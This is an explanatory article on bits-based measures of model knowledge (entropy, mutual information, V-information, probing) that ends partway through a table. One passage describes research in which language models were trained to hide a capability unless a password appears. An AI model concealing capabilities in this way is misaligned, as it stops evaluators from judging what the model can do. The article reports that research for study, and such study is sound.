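# Can Usable-Information Measures Quantify What a Trained Model Knows?

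## Benchmark accuracy, bits, and three meanings of what a model knows

Usable-information measures express in bits how much a reader with limited computing power can predict from a body of data. Machine-learning researchers apply them to trained neural networks, especially language models (networks trained to predict text), to quantify what a model knows. The usual measure is benchmark accuracy, the share of a fixed set of test questions that the model answers correctly. Accuracy is easy to measure and explain. People disagree about whether bits are a better measure, partly over the mathematics and partly over what "know" should mean for a machine.

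Suppose two models, A and B, each get 25% right on a test with four options per question, the score expected from blind guessing. An engineer then briefly trains each model on questions and answers from the same subject. Model A reaches a high score after one example, while Model B needs thousands. One question and its answer cannot contain a whole subject, so Model A must have had most of it before this training, even though both models started with the same score.

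*Bits That Count* documents this contrast in real language models. When a model already had a capability, a single example, in many cases carrying only a few bits, could unlock a large fraction of its maximum performance. Reaching a comparable level in a model that lacked the capability took orders of magnitude more information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how much of the model has to change. Language models commonly have billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. Training only 10 to 100 of them, chosen at random, closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully retrained one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Even at 32 bits each, a hundred parameters hold only 3,200 bits, about 400 characters of plain text, which is enough to point to a skill the model already has but leaves very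 little room to encode a new one.

A high score can also mislead. If the person who wrote the test tended to make the correct option the longest, a model can score well just by picking the longest option.

### Entropy, codelength and cross-entropy

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, founded the theory behind all the measures in bits. In this theory, information depends only on probability, not on a message's content. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, explain that a reader gains one bit each time they rule out half of the remaining probability. An outcome of probability $p$ therefore carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so rare outcomes carry more than common ones.

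Entropy is the average of this quantity over everything that might happen:

$$H(Y)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(y)}$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has an entropy of 0.88 bits, the probability-weighted average of 0.51 bits for heads and 1.74 bits for tails. Its entropy is slightly lower than the fair coin's because the result is slightly easier to guess. Four equally likely options have an entropy of 2 bits. If their probabilities are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy drops to 1.57 bits.

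Entropy is also the average number of bits the best possible code uses to state the outcome. Sayir (2014), in *3F1 Information Theory Course*, works through the uneven four-option case. A code with two binary digits for every option uses 2 bits per outcome, while one that writes the most likely option as 0, the next as 10 and the last two as 110 and 111 uses 1.6 bits on average. No code can average less than 1.57 bits, but one that encodes many outcomes together can get arbitrarily close.

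Any set of predictions can serve as a code, including those of a machine learning model. If a model gives the right answer probability $q$, the codelength of that answer is $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. On a four-option question, the codelength is 0.74 bits if the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, 2 bits if it gives each option 0.25, and 3.32 bits if it gives the right answer only 0.1.

Cross-entropy is the average codelength when outcomes follow the true probabilities $p$ and the code follows the model's probabilities $q$:

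$$H(p,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2\frac{1}{q(y)}$$

Cross-entropy is smallest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, and it then equals the entropy. For the 70% coin, predicting 70% gives a cross-entropy of 0.88 bits per toss, and predicting 50% gives 1 bit. Predicting 90% gives 1.10 bits, which is worse than treating the coin as fair. Cross-entropy is the usual "loss" that developers train language models to reduce, so any fall in that loss reduces codelength.

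Codelength can reflect partial knowledge that accuracy misses. Suppose that on every four-option question a model rules out two options, then assigns probability 0.49 to the right answer and 0.51 to a wrong one. Its accuracy is zero, worse than guessing, but its codelength is 1.03 bits per question, compared with 2 bits for uniform guessing.

Measuring in bits instead of percentages still does not distinguish Models A and B if both spread their probability evenly over the four options, because both then have a cross-entropy of 2 bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) makes the general point that a latent capability may look exactly like an absent one if we compare only demonstrated behaviour. Telling them apart requires looking inside the network or watching what happens when its training continues.

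### Mutual information, and what a network can do to it

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable lowers the entropy of another. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the standard definition, which for an input $X$ and a label $Y$ reads

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the entropy left in $Y$ once $X$ is known. A hint that rules out two of four equally likely options leaves 1 bit out of 2, so it carries 1 bit of mutual information with the answer. A friend who watches a fair coin and reports it correctly 70% of the time leaves 0.88 bits out of 1. The report is worth only 0.12 bits, which may surprise readers who think of 70% as a decent score.

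Now let a second friend, just as unreliable, pass on what the first one reported. The message that arrives is right 58% of the time and carries about 0.02 bits. The second friend could have been more careful, but no amount of care or ingenuity would have brought the figure above 0.12, because the second friend never saw the coin. This is the data processing inequality. For any processing $f$, whether it follows a fixed rule or involves chance,

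$$I(f(X);Y)\le I(X;Y)$$

A neural network does this kind of processing. Its input, such as a sentence split into word fragments, enters as lists of numbers. Each stage of the calculation, called a layer, combines the numbers from the previous layer into new ones. The layers multiply these numbers by weights, which make up nearly all of a model's parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The network computes the intermediate results, called activations, anew for each input.

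Each layer takes input only from the one before it, so the layers form a chain like the two friends. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015) points out that later layers therefore cannot recover information about the label that an earlier layer has lost. No layer can have more mutual information with a label than the input has. If a photograph is labeled "cat", its raw pixels already contain all the information about that label that the last layer will contain.

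Training does not avoid this inequality. Once training ends, the weights are constants, part of the processing $f$, and the inequality holds for every $f$, trained or random. So if mutual information were the measure of what a network has learned about cats, learning could never add anything. Yet something has improved between the pixels and the last layer, because a very simple rule can read the answer off the last layer, while no simple rule can read it off the pixels. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) compares the raw digits of an image file with a picture. The digits contain more information, but a person looking for a cat would want the picture. The paper concludes that networks distil representations that are useful for computation, and that information content in Shannon's sense is the wrong description of what they achieve. *Divergence, Entropy,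 Information* (2017) adds that processing can make a computation tractable but cannot make up for missing data.

Mutual information is best read as an upper limit on the information a reader can extract. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, point out that a reader reaches this limit only with full knowledge of the true probabilities. Real readers have limited data and computing power, so they extract less.

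### Activations, weights and performance

Researchers mainly use probes and fine-tuning to look beyond a model's ordinary answers. A probe is a small predictor trained to predict some property from the model's activations. For example, researchers might run a few thousand true and false sentences through a model, record the activations at one layer, fit a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart, and test it on new sentences. This leaves the model unchanged. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model itself on a smaller, more specific set of examples, adjusting some or all of its weights. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning, reduces the number of weights to train by freezing the original ones and training a small added set, called an adapter.

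These tools measure different things, and the phrase "what the model knows" covers at least three of them.

What a model knows can mean the information in its activations on a particular input. Mutual information gives an upper limit on this information. Researchers also use probes to compute other measures, including V-information, which counts only what a chosen set of predictors can extract, and description length, which also accounts for the complexity of the predictor. All of these measures concern one kind of input at a time. If a user types a telephone number into a prompt, the activations will carry that number while the model processes the prompt, even though the model never learned it and won't retain it in the next conversation.

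A telephone number that the model memorised in training is another sort of knowledge, stored in the weights. Researchers estimate how much of this knowledge a model holds by training it on material whose information content they control, then counting how many bits it has retained. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) did this with facts in the form of triples, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), and found that models stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter was stored in only 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of such facts. This estimate of capacity doesn't identify which facts a given model has stored.

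These counts also depend on the criterion for treating information as stored. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* describes adapters trained on random sequences, where the only things to learn are the sequences and their overall statistics.

Under the method in that 2026 paper, an adapter scores above zero only when the codelength of a training sequence falls below 704 bits. With the largest dataset on one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the adapter scored zero. Yet training had cut the codelength of random sequences it had never seen from 1,068 bits to about 840, so the adapter had learned the general statistics of the material despite its score of zero.

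A third meaning of what a model knows is the performance that someone can draw out of it, which is usually what concerns people who worry about what a model might do. The measure is again a test score, but one taken after evaluators have tried better prompts, worked examples or some fine-tuning. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note numerous cases in which people drew previously unseen capabilities out of a model, sometimes long after its release. To study the problem under controlled conditions, they trained language models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password. The weights of such a model support the skill even when a tester without the password sees none of it.

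### Elicitation and teaching

Fine-tuning is an awkward way to find out what a model could already do, because it may add the capability the tester is looking for. This is the reason for distinguishing elicitation, which uses prompting or light training to bring out a capability the model already has, from teaching, which is training that gives the model a capability it lacked. In the opening example, the engineer elicited Model A's score and taught Model B. Most real training presumably does some of each, so *Bits That Count* examines which predominates.

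Donoway and colleagues use an example to explain how so little data can elicit so much from a model. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might correctly reply "4", "A simple addition problem", or "2 × 2". If it can produce any of these, it already knows the arithmetic and only needs to learn which kind of reply the questioner wants, and one example may be enough for that. A model that cannot add gets no such benefit from one example.

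The difference matters for safety. Donoway and colleagues argue that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability with very little data and computing, whereas a capability the model must be taught presents a higher and more predictable barrier. A developer who has seen only a chance-level score on, say, a test of dangerous chemistry does not know whether the model has a latent capability or would need to be taught it.

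There are five competing views of the right measurement. On the Shannon view, a model's knowledge of a property is the mutual information between its activations and that property, however hard the information is to extract. On the usable-information view, only what a reader with stated limits can predict counts, so computation can create usable information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formalised this view. The description-length view counts all the bits needed to send the labels, including the bits needed to convey the predictor, so properties that are easy to extract score better. On the compression view, a model is more intelligent if it encodes a broad range of data in fewer bits. The behavioural view doesn't use bits, and instead measures how well the model performs after capable people have tried their best to elicit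 that performance.

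## The Shannon view, on which knowledge is mutual information

On the Shannon view, a model's activations hold a definite amount of information about a property, regardless of who reads them or how well. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) make the case for this view in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They wanted to know how much information about grammar is in the activations of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. One of their tasks was to tag each word with its part of speech, which can't always be determined from the word alone. For example, "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "we love cats".

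If $T$ is the tag and $R$ the activations for a word, the quantity to measure is $I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$. Nobody knows the true $H(T\mid R)$, but the cross-entropy of a probe $q$ on new text can never be lower, on average, so

$$I(T;R)\ \ge\ H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

In English, the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe of BERT's activations left 0.23 bits of uncertainty. The activations therefore carry between 3.38 and 3.61 bits about the tag. A worse probe that left 1 bit would have given a correct but less useful lower bound of 2.61 bits.

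The Shannon view is attractive mainly because nobody has to decide which reader counts, and because a weak probe errs by underestimating the information present. If two laboratories disagree, they can therefore keep the higher figure.

Many researchers nevertheless prefer simple probes, because they worry that a powerful one will learn the task instead of revealing what the model encodes. Pimentel and colleagues call this distinction a false dichotomy. They recommend the best-performing probe available, whatever its size, because a probe can learn to predict tags from activations only if the activations carry information about the tags.

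### The sentence already contains its grammar

The same theory has an awkward consequence. By the data processing inequality, a model's activations cannot hold more information about grammar than the sentence $S$ they come from. Now suppose that no two sentences produce the same activations. Someone with unlimited computing power could then work backwards from the activations to the sentence. Working backwards is also processing, so the inequality applies a second time. Writing $f$ for the model,

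$$I(T;S)\ \ge\ I(T;f(S))\ \ge\ I(T;f^{-1}(f(S)))\ =\ I(T;S)$$

The two ends of the inequality are equal, so every term between them is equal too. The activations therefore hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and we know this before running the model. Pimentel and colleagues give the proof under the heading "You Know Nothing, BERT" and accept that, on their own definition, looking for syntax in these activations makes no sense.

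They assumed that activations are unique, reasoning that two lists of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models, different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last position. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none with the same activations.

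The proof also covers networks with random weights, so an untrained network that outputs gibberish holds as much information about a sentence's grammar as a trained one.

### Measuring the gain over single words

Pimentel and colleagues respond by comparing the activations with a baseline. A control function $c$ strips the context from a word's activations and leaves only the word's identity. The information gain is what the full activations add:

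$$G=I(T;R)-I(T;c(R))$$

They represented the bare word in two ways. One used fastText vectors, which are pretrained on large amounts of text. The other gave each word an arbitrary identifier, so the probe had to learn everything about the word from the tagged examples. The 2020 paper *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* compares this approach with an older baseline, which tests how well a probe memorises random labels. It finds that the two have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy.

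The experiments covered a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages: Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Turkish and Urdu. For each estimate, the researchers trained 50 probes and kept the one that did best on validation data. A second task, dependency labelling, asked for the grammatical relation between two linked words, such as subject or object. These are the results for three of the languages, in bits:

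| Task and language | Entropy of the label | Left after reading BERT | Left after reading fastText | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Dependency, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Dependency, Korean | 4.17 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
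| Dependency, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages, and never by more than 9% of the label's entropy. It beat fastText on dependency labels in all eleven, but the gain was largest in English, at 12%, and was below 5% in five languages.

The negative figures cannot be true gains, because anyone who has the activations also has the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative figures to the finite training data, which left the probe further from the truth with BERT's activations than with fastText's.

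The two baselines show the same problem. A fastText vector and an arbitrary identifier both specify the word, so in theory they carry the same information about its tag. Yet in English the probes left 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the tag with fastText and 0.64 with the identifier. This difference should be zero, but at 0.25 bits it is larger than BERT's gain over fastText on the same task.

The method would fail even with perfect probes, because they would measure how much information the rest of a sentence adds to a single word. That is a fact about English, so the result would be the same for any model with unique activations. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future work find a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

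### A reader who has to learn from data

Pimentel and Cotterell took up the problem by changing the reader. Theirs is a Bayesian agent, which starts with beliefs about how labels relate to activations and updates them on a dataset $\mathbf{d}_N$ of $N$ examples. Bayesian mutual information is the improvement in the agent's predictions when it also sees the activations:

$$I_\theta(R\to T\mid \mathbf{d}_N)=H_\theta(T\mid \mathbf{d}_N)-H_\theta(T\mid R,\mathbf{d}_N)$$

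Both terms are cross-entropies, so a mistaken agent pays for its mistakes.

The result can be negative. Suppose someone draws one card from each of two shuffled decks, and an agent wrongly believes that the suits tend to match. Before seeing the first card, the agent gives each suit of the second a probability of 1/4, for a log loss of 2 bits. After seeing the first card, it gives the matching suit 2/5 and the others 1/5 each. Its log loss is then 1.32 bits a quarter of the time and 2.32 bits otherwise, or 2.07 bits on average. The result is therefore −0.07 bits, although the true mutual information is zero.

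The data processing inequality also fails for such an agent, so processing can add information. An agent that has seen a hundred tagged sentences will not recognise many of the words in the next one. If a model's activations place unfamiliar nouns close to familiar ones, the agent can tag words it has never seen.

With unlimited data, the measure converges to ordinary mutual information if the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Otherwise it converges to V-information, which depends on the set of predictors allowed. The measure therefore distinguishes representations by how fast it rises as data accumulate.

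Pimentel and Cotterell plotted these curves for English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using datasets ranging from a single example to a full collection of annotated sentences. With more data, random word vectors slowly approached fastText, as they should if both only identify the word. In English, information was easier to extract from ALBERT, a relative of BERT, than from BERT. With very little data on dependency labels, the values for fastText stayed positive, but those for BERT and its relatives were negative because the probe overfitted their long vectors.

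These results match what practitioners see much better than the Shannon figures do. However, the number now depends on the agent's starting beliefs, its type of probe and the dataset, and the main argument for mutual information was that it did not depend on such choices.

### Estimating large amounts of information

Mutual information with a part-of-speech tag is easy to estimate because the tag has fewer than 4 bits of entropy. Estimation is much harder when both variables are high-dimensional, such as an image and a layer's activations. In that case, researchers usually train a network to tell true pairs from random ones.

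In contrastive predictive coding (CPC), the network sees a batch of $n$ pairs and tries to pick out each item's true partner from the $n$ candidates. Identifying one of $n$ candidates gives at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so the estimate of mutual information cannot exceed that even if the network never makes a mistake. A batch of 1,024 limits the estimate to 10 bits. An estimate of 20 bits would need a batch of over a million, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the batch size.

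The NWJ estimator, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, has no such cap. It uses the ratio between how often a pair occurs and how often it would occur by chance, and averages this ratio over randomly matched pairs. When mutual information is high, a few extremely rare pairs with enormous ratios dominate the average, and most samples miss them. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that even with perfectly known ratios

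$$\mathrm{Var}\ \ge\ \frac{e^{I}-1}{n}$$

where $I$ is the true mutual information in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). With 1,024 samples and a true value of 10 bits, the standard deviation is at least 1.4 bits. At 20 bits it is at least 46 bits, more than twice the quantity being measured.

A better estimator would not entirely remove the difficulty. McAllester and Stratos (2018) show in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that any method that gives a reliable lower bound without assumptions about the data will rarely give one above $2\ln N+5$ nats from $N$ samples. For a million samples, that limit is 47 bits, however large the true mutual information is.

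Estimators also fail well below that limit. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, paired different images of the same handwritten digit, so that each pair shared only the digit's identity, which amounts to 3.3 bits. One estimator using the NWJ formula was wrong by almost 2 bits. On small colour photographs, estimators of this kind failed on the raw pixels but came within 0.05 bits of the true value once a separate network had compressed each image to 16 numbers. Compression cannot have added mutual information, but it made the information easier to find. In practice, then, the estimates depend on how easy the information is to find, which has no effect on Shannon mutual information itself.

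Newer estimators built on diffusion models handle large values better, but they have their own biases. Foresti and colleagues found that one estimated about 100 nats on an artificial dataset whose true value was 128, and only about 50 after a rescaling that left the true value unchanged. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Its neural estimators became reliable up to about 10 bits when a few underlying dimensions accounted for the dependence and there was enough data to resolve them.

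### Infinite and constant values

Researchers have tried to track the mutual information between a network's input and its activations to see whether training makes the network discard irrelevant detail. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) explains why this quantity is not useful to estimate in many deterministic networks, which always turn the same input into the same activations.

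The layers of such a network often pass each number through a smooth, strictly increasing function such as the sigmoid. This function may map two different numbers to very close values, but never to the same value, so an ideal reader can still tell them apart. If the network's inputs come from a discrete set, such as all possible texts, the mutual information equals the entropy of the inputs, whatever the weights. If the inputs are continuous, the mutual information is infinite, because a real number has infinitely many digits and the activations preserve all of them.

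Yet earlier experimenters had published curves in which this quantity rose and fell during training. They had sorted the activations into bins before calculating it. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy attribute the changes to this binning, which made the estimates track how tightly the activations clustered. The 2018 paper *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* likewise warns that an estimate of an infinite quantity reveals more about the estimator and the dataset than about the network.

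*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) shows, however, that the value can be finite in networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so can destroy information. Adding random noise to the activations also makes the value finite and dependent on the weights, but someone has to choose how much noise to add.

### A limit on every reader

Mutual information is still the right measure of what the best possible reader could extract. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) note in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that V-information becomes Shannon's measure when the set of predictors is unrestricted. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that their agent cannot extract more than the true mutual information, provided that its guesses without the activations are at least as accurate as the average of its guesses with them. Otherwise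 the agent could appear to gain information merely by correcting a bad first guess.

Probes alone cannot establish an upper bound on the mutual information, because each probe gives only a lower bound. The upper bound has to come from an argument, such as one based on the entropy of the label or the data processing inequality.

For privacy, mutual information matters more than any probe's score, because no algorithm could recover names from activations that had zero mutual information with them. A company might store a model's activations instead of its users' messages, and point out that its own probes cannot read names from them. But Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that reconstructs text from activations, given the model and the activations at every position of one layer. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens (words or word fragments) each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, a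 small, older model, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. The company therefore could not tell from its probes' failure what someone with this algorithm could read.

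## The usable-information view, on which knowledge is what a bounded reader can predict

Suppose an army intercepts its opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But an intelligence officer with limited computing power and no key learns almost nothing from them. To account for this difference, Xu and colleagues make the reader's limits part of the measurement.

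They illustrate the idea with RSA, an encryption method in which anyone can know the key for encrypting a message but only the recipient holds the key for decrypting it. Let $X$ be an encrypted text, $t$ the decryption procedure, and $Y$ something we want to predict, such as the topic of the message. With unlimited computing power, a reader could turn the plain text into the encrypted text or back again, so both have the same mutual information with the topic. For a language-processing program that cannot break codes, however, the usable information $I_{\mathcal V}$ is very different:

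$$I_{\mathcal V}(t(X)\to Y)\ >\ I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)\ \approx\ 0$$

Decryption creates usable information, even though the data processing inequality rules out any gain in mutual information. A neural network can do the same, so on this view, unlike the Shannon view, learning can add information.

Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* compares boxes that take in hard logic puzzles. One box prints a unique serial number for each puzzle. The number identifies the puzzle, so no mutual information is lost, but it doesn't help anyone solve the puzzle. Another box prints the solution in a code of two nonsense words, and a reader only has to work out which word means "true". Hewitt concludes that a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict, though people dispute whether easy prediction amounts to knowledge.

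### Defining the reader

Xu and colleagues describe a reader by a predictive family $\mathcal V$, the set of predictors the reader may use. Each predictor $f$ must give a probability to every possible label, both when it receives an input $x$ and when it receives no input, written $\varnothing$. The family might contain all linear classifiers, or every version of BERT that fine-tuning could produce.

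The V-entropy is the lowest average codelength that the family can achieve without the input, and the conditional V-entropy is the lowest it can achieve with the input:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big]$$

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb E$ is the average over the true distribution of inputs and labels, and "inf" is the lowest value that predictors in the family can reach or approach. V-information, written $I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)$, is the first quantity minus the second. It measures how many bits per label the input saves the reader.

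The family must also satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. If any predictor in the family outputs some set of probabilities $P$, the family must contain a predictor that outputs $P$ for every input and also when it receives no input. The reader can therefore always ignore the input, which a neural network can usually do by setting some of its weights to zero.

Optional ignorance ensures that V-information is never negative. The family contains a predictor that ignores the input and always makes the same predictions as the best predictor without it, so having the input cannot make the best achievable loss worse. The Bayesian agent of Pimentel and Cotterell could lose bits by acting on a mistaken belief, but V-information assumes that the reader has already found the best predictor in the family. If the input and the label are independent, V-information is zero.

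Enlarging the family cannot raise either entropy. V-information is the difference between the two, so it could still rise or fall. But most classifiers can match the overall label frequencies, and in that case the first entropy is the same for both families. V-information is then at least as high for the larger family.

### Direction and special cases

Unlike mutual information, V-information can be greater in one direction than in the other. A computer can quickly multiply two large primes, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from their product on an ordinary computer. For a reader limited to fast algorithms, the primes are therefore far more informative about the product than the product is about the primes.

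Xu and colleagues used this property to predict which genes regulate which others, since regulation also has a direction. On a simulated dataset of 20 genes with 660 measurements, V-information identified the true links better than four estimators of mutual information.

They also tried to put video frames in order. In one set of 20-frame videos, two digits moved according to fixed rules, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information, which therefore couldn't be used to order them. When they limited the reader to a particular image-prediction network, they could recover the order of frames that were fewer than nine steps apart.

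Mutual information is a special case of V-information, because when the family of predictors is unlimited, the best predictor outputs the true probabilities.

The other special case applies when the label is a number. Suppose each predictor outputs a bell curve with a fixed variance of 1/2, centred on a linear function of the input. The log loss is then the squared error plus a constant, and V-information in nats is

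$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=R^2\cdot\mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the label's variance that linear regression explains. If the variance is 2 and $R^2$ is 0.6, V-information is 1.2 nats. Anyone who reports the $R^2$ of a linear probe is therefore already reporting usable information, apart from the scale. The scale depends on the units: measuring the label in centimetres instead of metres would multiply its V-information by 10,000 and leave $R^2$ unchanged.

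### What confidence does to the number of bits

Suppose a probe predicts a yes-or-no label, with each answer equally common. Without the input, the best prediction is 50%, which costs 1 bit. With the input, the probe gives its chosen answer a probability of 90% and is right 90% of the time, so it is calibrated. Its average codelength is

$$0.9\times\log_2\frac{1}{0.9}+0.1\times\log_2\frac{1}{0.1}=0.469\text{ bits}$$

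The estimated V-information is $1-0.469=0.531$ bits.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced a version for single examples. Let $g$ be the best predictor without the input and $g'$ the best predictor with it. The pointwise V-information of an input $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x\to y)=\log_2 g'[x](y)-\log_2 g[\varnothing](y)$$

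The calibrated probe scores 0.85 bits when it is right and −2.32 bits when it is wrong. The second score is negative because the reader would have done better by guessing 50%. The average is $0.9\times0.85-0.1\times2.32$, which is 0.531 bits when calculated from the unrounded values.

Two other probes give exactly the same answers with more confidence:

| Confidence | Accuracy | Value of a right answer | Value of a wrong answer | Average |
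|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.85 | −2.32 | 0.531 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.99 | −5.64 | 0.32 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 1.00 | −8.97 | 0.002 |

V-information depends on the best predictor in the family, so if the family also contains the 90% version, the true value is at least 0.531 bits. The low averages from the overconfident probes are poor estimates of that value and do not mean that the input carries less usable information. Anyone who reports bits from a probe should therefore check its calibration first.

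In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) avoid the problem by using a different unit. They define what a model knows as V-information for a linear reader, but estimate it with AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. They asked a 0.6-billion-parameter language model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered "yes" every time.

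A linear probe of the model's activations reached an AUC of 0.964. Without a probe, the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.887. This difference ranked the conclusions well but was always large enough to produce a "yes". Shifting every score by the same amount does not change AUC, but log loss would penalise the shift heavily unless the reader could correct it.

### How much data the estimate needs

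Nobody has the true distribution of inputs and labels, so researchers estimate V-information from a dataset. Xu and colleagues proved a limit on the error. Let $\hat I_{\mathcal V}$ be the estimate from fitting the best predictors to a dataset $D$ of $|D|$ examples. With probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$\big|I_{\mathcal V}-\hat I_{\mathcal V}\big|\ \le\ 4\,\mathfrak R_{|D|}(\mathcal G_{\mathcal V})+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{|D|}}$$

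The second term accounts for random variation in which examples are sampled. $B$ limits how extreme the predictors' log-probabilities can be, since one extreme prediction can move the average a long way. A smaller $\delta$ makes the bound more certain to hold but also wider, while more examples make it narrower.

The first term measures how flexible the family is. $\mathcal G_{\mathcal V}$ is the set of log-probability functions that the predictors produce, and $\mathfrak R$ is its Rademacher complexity. If each example gets a random plus or minus sign, Rademacher complexity is how well, on average, the best-matching predictor's log-probabilities match the signs. The signs are noise, so a high value means that the family can fit noise.

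Adding predictors gives the family more chances to match the signs, so the complexity cannot fall, and the bound weakens as the family grows. A network that can memorise the whole dataset can match almost any pattern, so the bound guarantees little. A very small family, however, may miss the relationship between input and label. For typical families, the first term shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data.

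The bound is loose even before we count the family's flexibility. Suppose no predictor gives a probability below one in a thousand, so that $B$ is about 10 bits, and we want 95% certainty. With 10,000 examples, the second term alone is 0.54 bits, more than all the V-information in the worked example. It takes a million examples to reduce that term to 0.05 bits. The theorem is more useful for showing that the error shrinks with more data. McAllester and Stratos showed that no comparable guarantee exists for large values of mutual information.

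In practice, researchers train a predictor on one part of the data and measure its loss on another. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) point out in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that this assumes training found the best predictor in the family, which nobody can guarantee for a large language model.

### Difficult examples, wrong labels and shortcuts

Ethayarajh and colleagues wanted to know why some datasets are harder than others for a given type of model. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on texts with their labels, and another on the same labels with an empty string in place of each text. The second copy could learn only how common each label was. For each example in a separate test set, they subtracted the second copy's log-probability for the correct label from the first copy's. The difference is the example's pointwise V-information, and they averaged these values to estimate V-information.

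Their main dataset was SNLI, which consists of pairs of sentences. The model has to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The labels for these are entailment, contradiction and neutral. They also used MultiNLI, which has the same task with more varied texts; CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical; and a collection of posts that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither.

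Ethayarajh and colleagues compared four language models on SNLI and found that V-information and accuracy ranked them in the same order: BART-base, BERT-base, DistilBERT-base and GPT2-small. The two measures diverged when training went on too long. After ten passes through the training data, V-information had fallen to its lowest point for all four models, while test accuracy had dropped only slightly from its peak. They explain that the models assigned less probability to right answers long before they began to give wrong ones.

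The pointwise values were fairly stable. On SNLI, values from different models correlated above 0.80, and values from repeated training runs of BERT correlated above 0.85. Examples on which human annotators agreed more had higher values on average. On CoLA, where BERT found less usable information, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65. On SNLI, MultiNLI and CoLA, BERT's predictions tended to be wrong for examples with values below about 0.5 bits, even though CoLA has two possible labels and the others have three.

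The lowest values helped the researchers find mistakes in the labels. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a laughing woman and the hypothesis is "The woman is not laughing." The dataset labels this as entailment, and the pair's pointwise value for BERT was −7.90 bits. In CoLA, "Cynthia chewed." is labeled "ungrammatical" and had a value of −3.51 bits, but the researchers judged that it might be acceptable English.

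However, a very low value does not prove that the label is wrong. The premise "Women enjoying a game of table tennis" implies that women are playing ping pong, yet the correct label had a value of −8.71 bits because BERT got the example wrong. Someone still has to read the examples to tell a wrong label from a gap in the model's abilities.

To look for shortcuts, the researchers removed or scrambled parts of the SNLI text and measured how much usable information remained. These are the average pointwise values for BERT, in bits:

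| Label | Original pair | Words in random order | Hypothesis only | Premise only | Words found in both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
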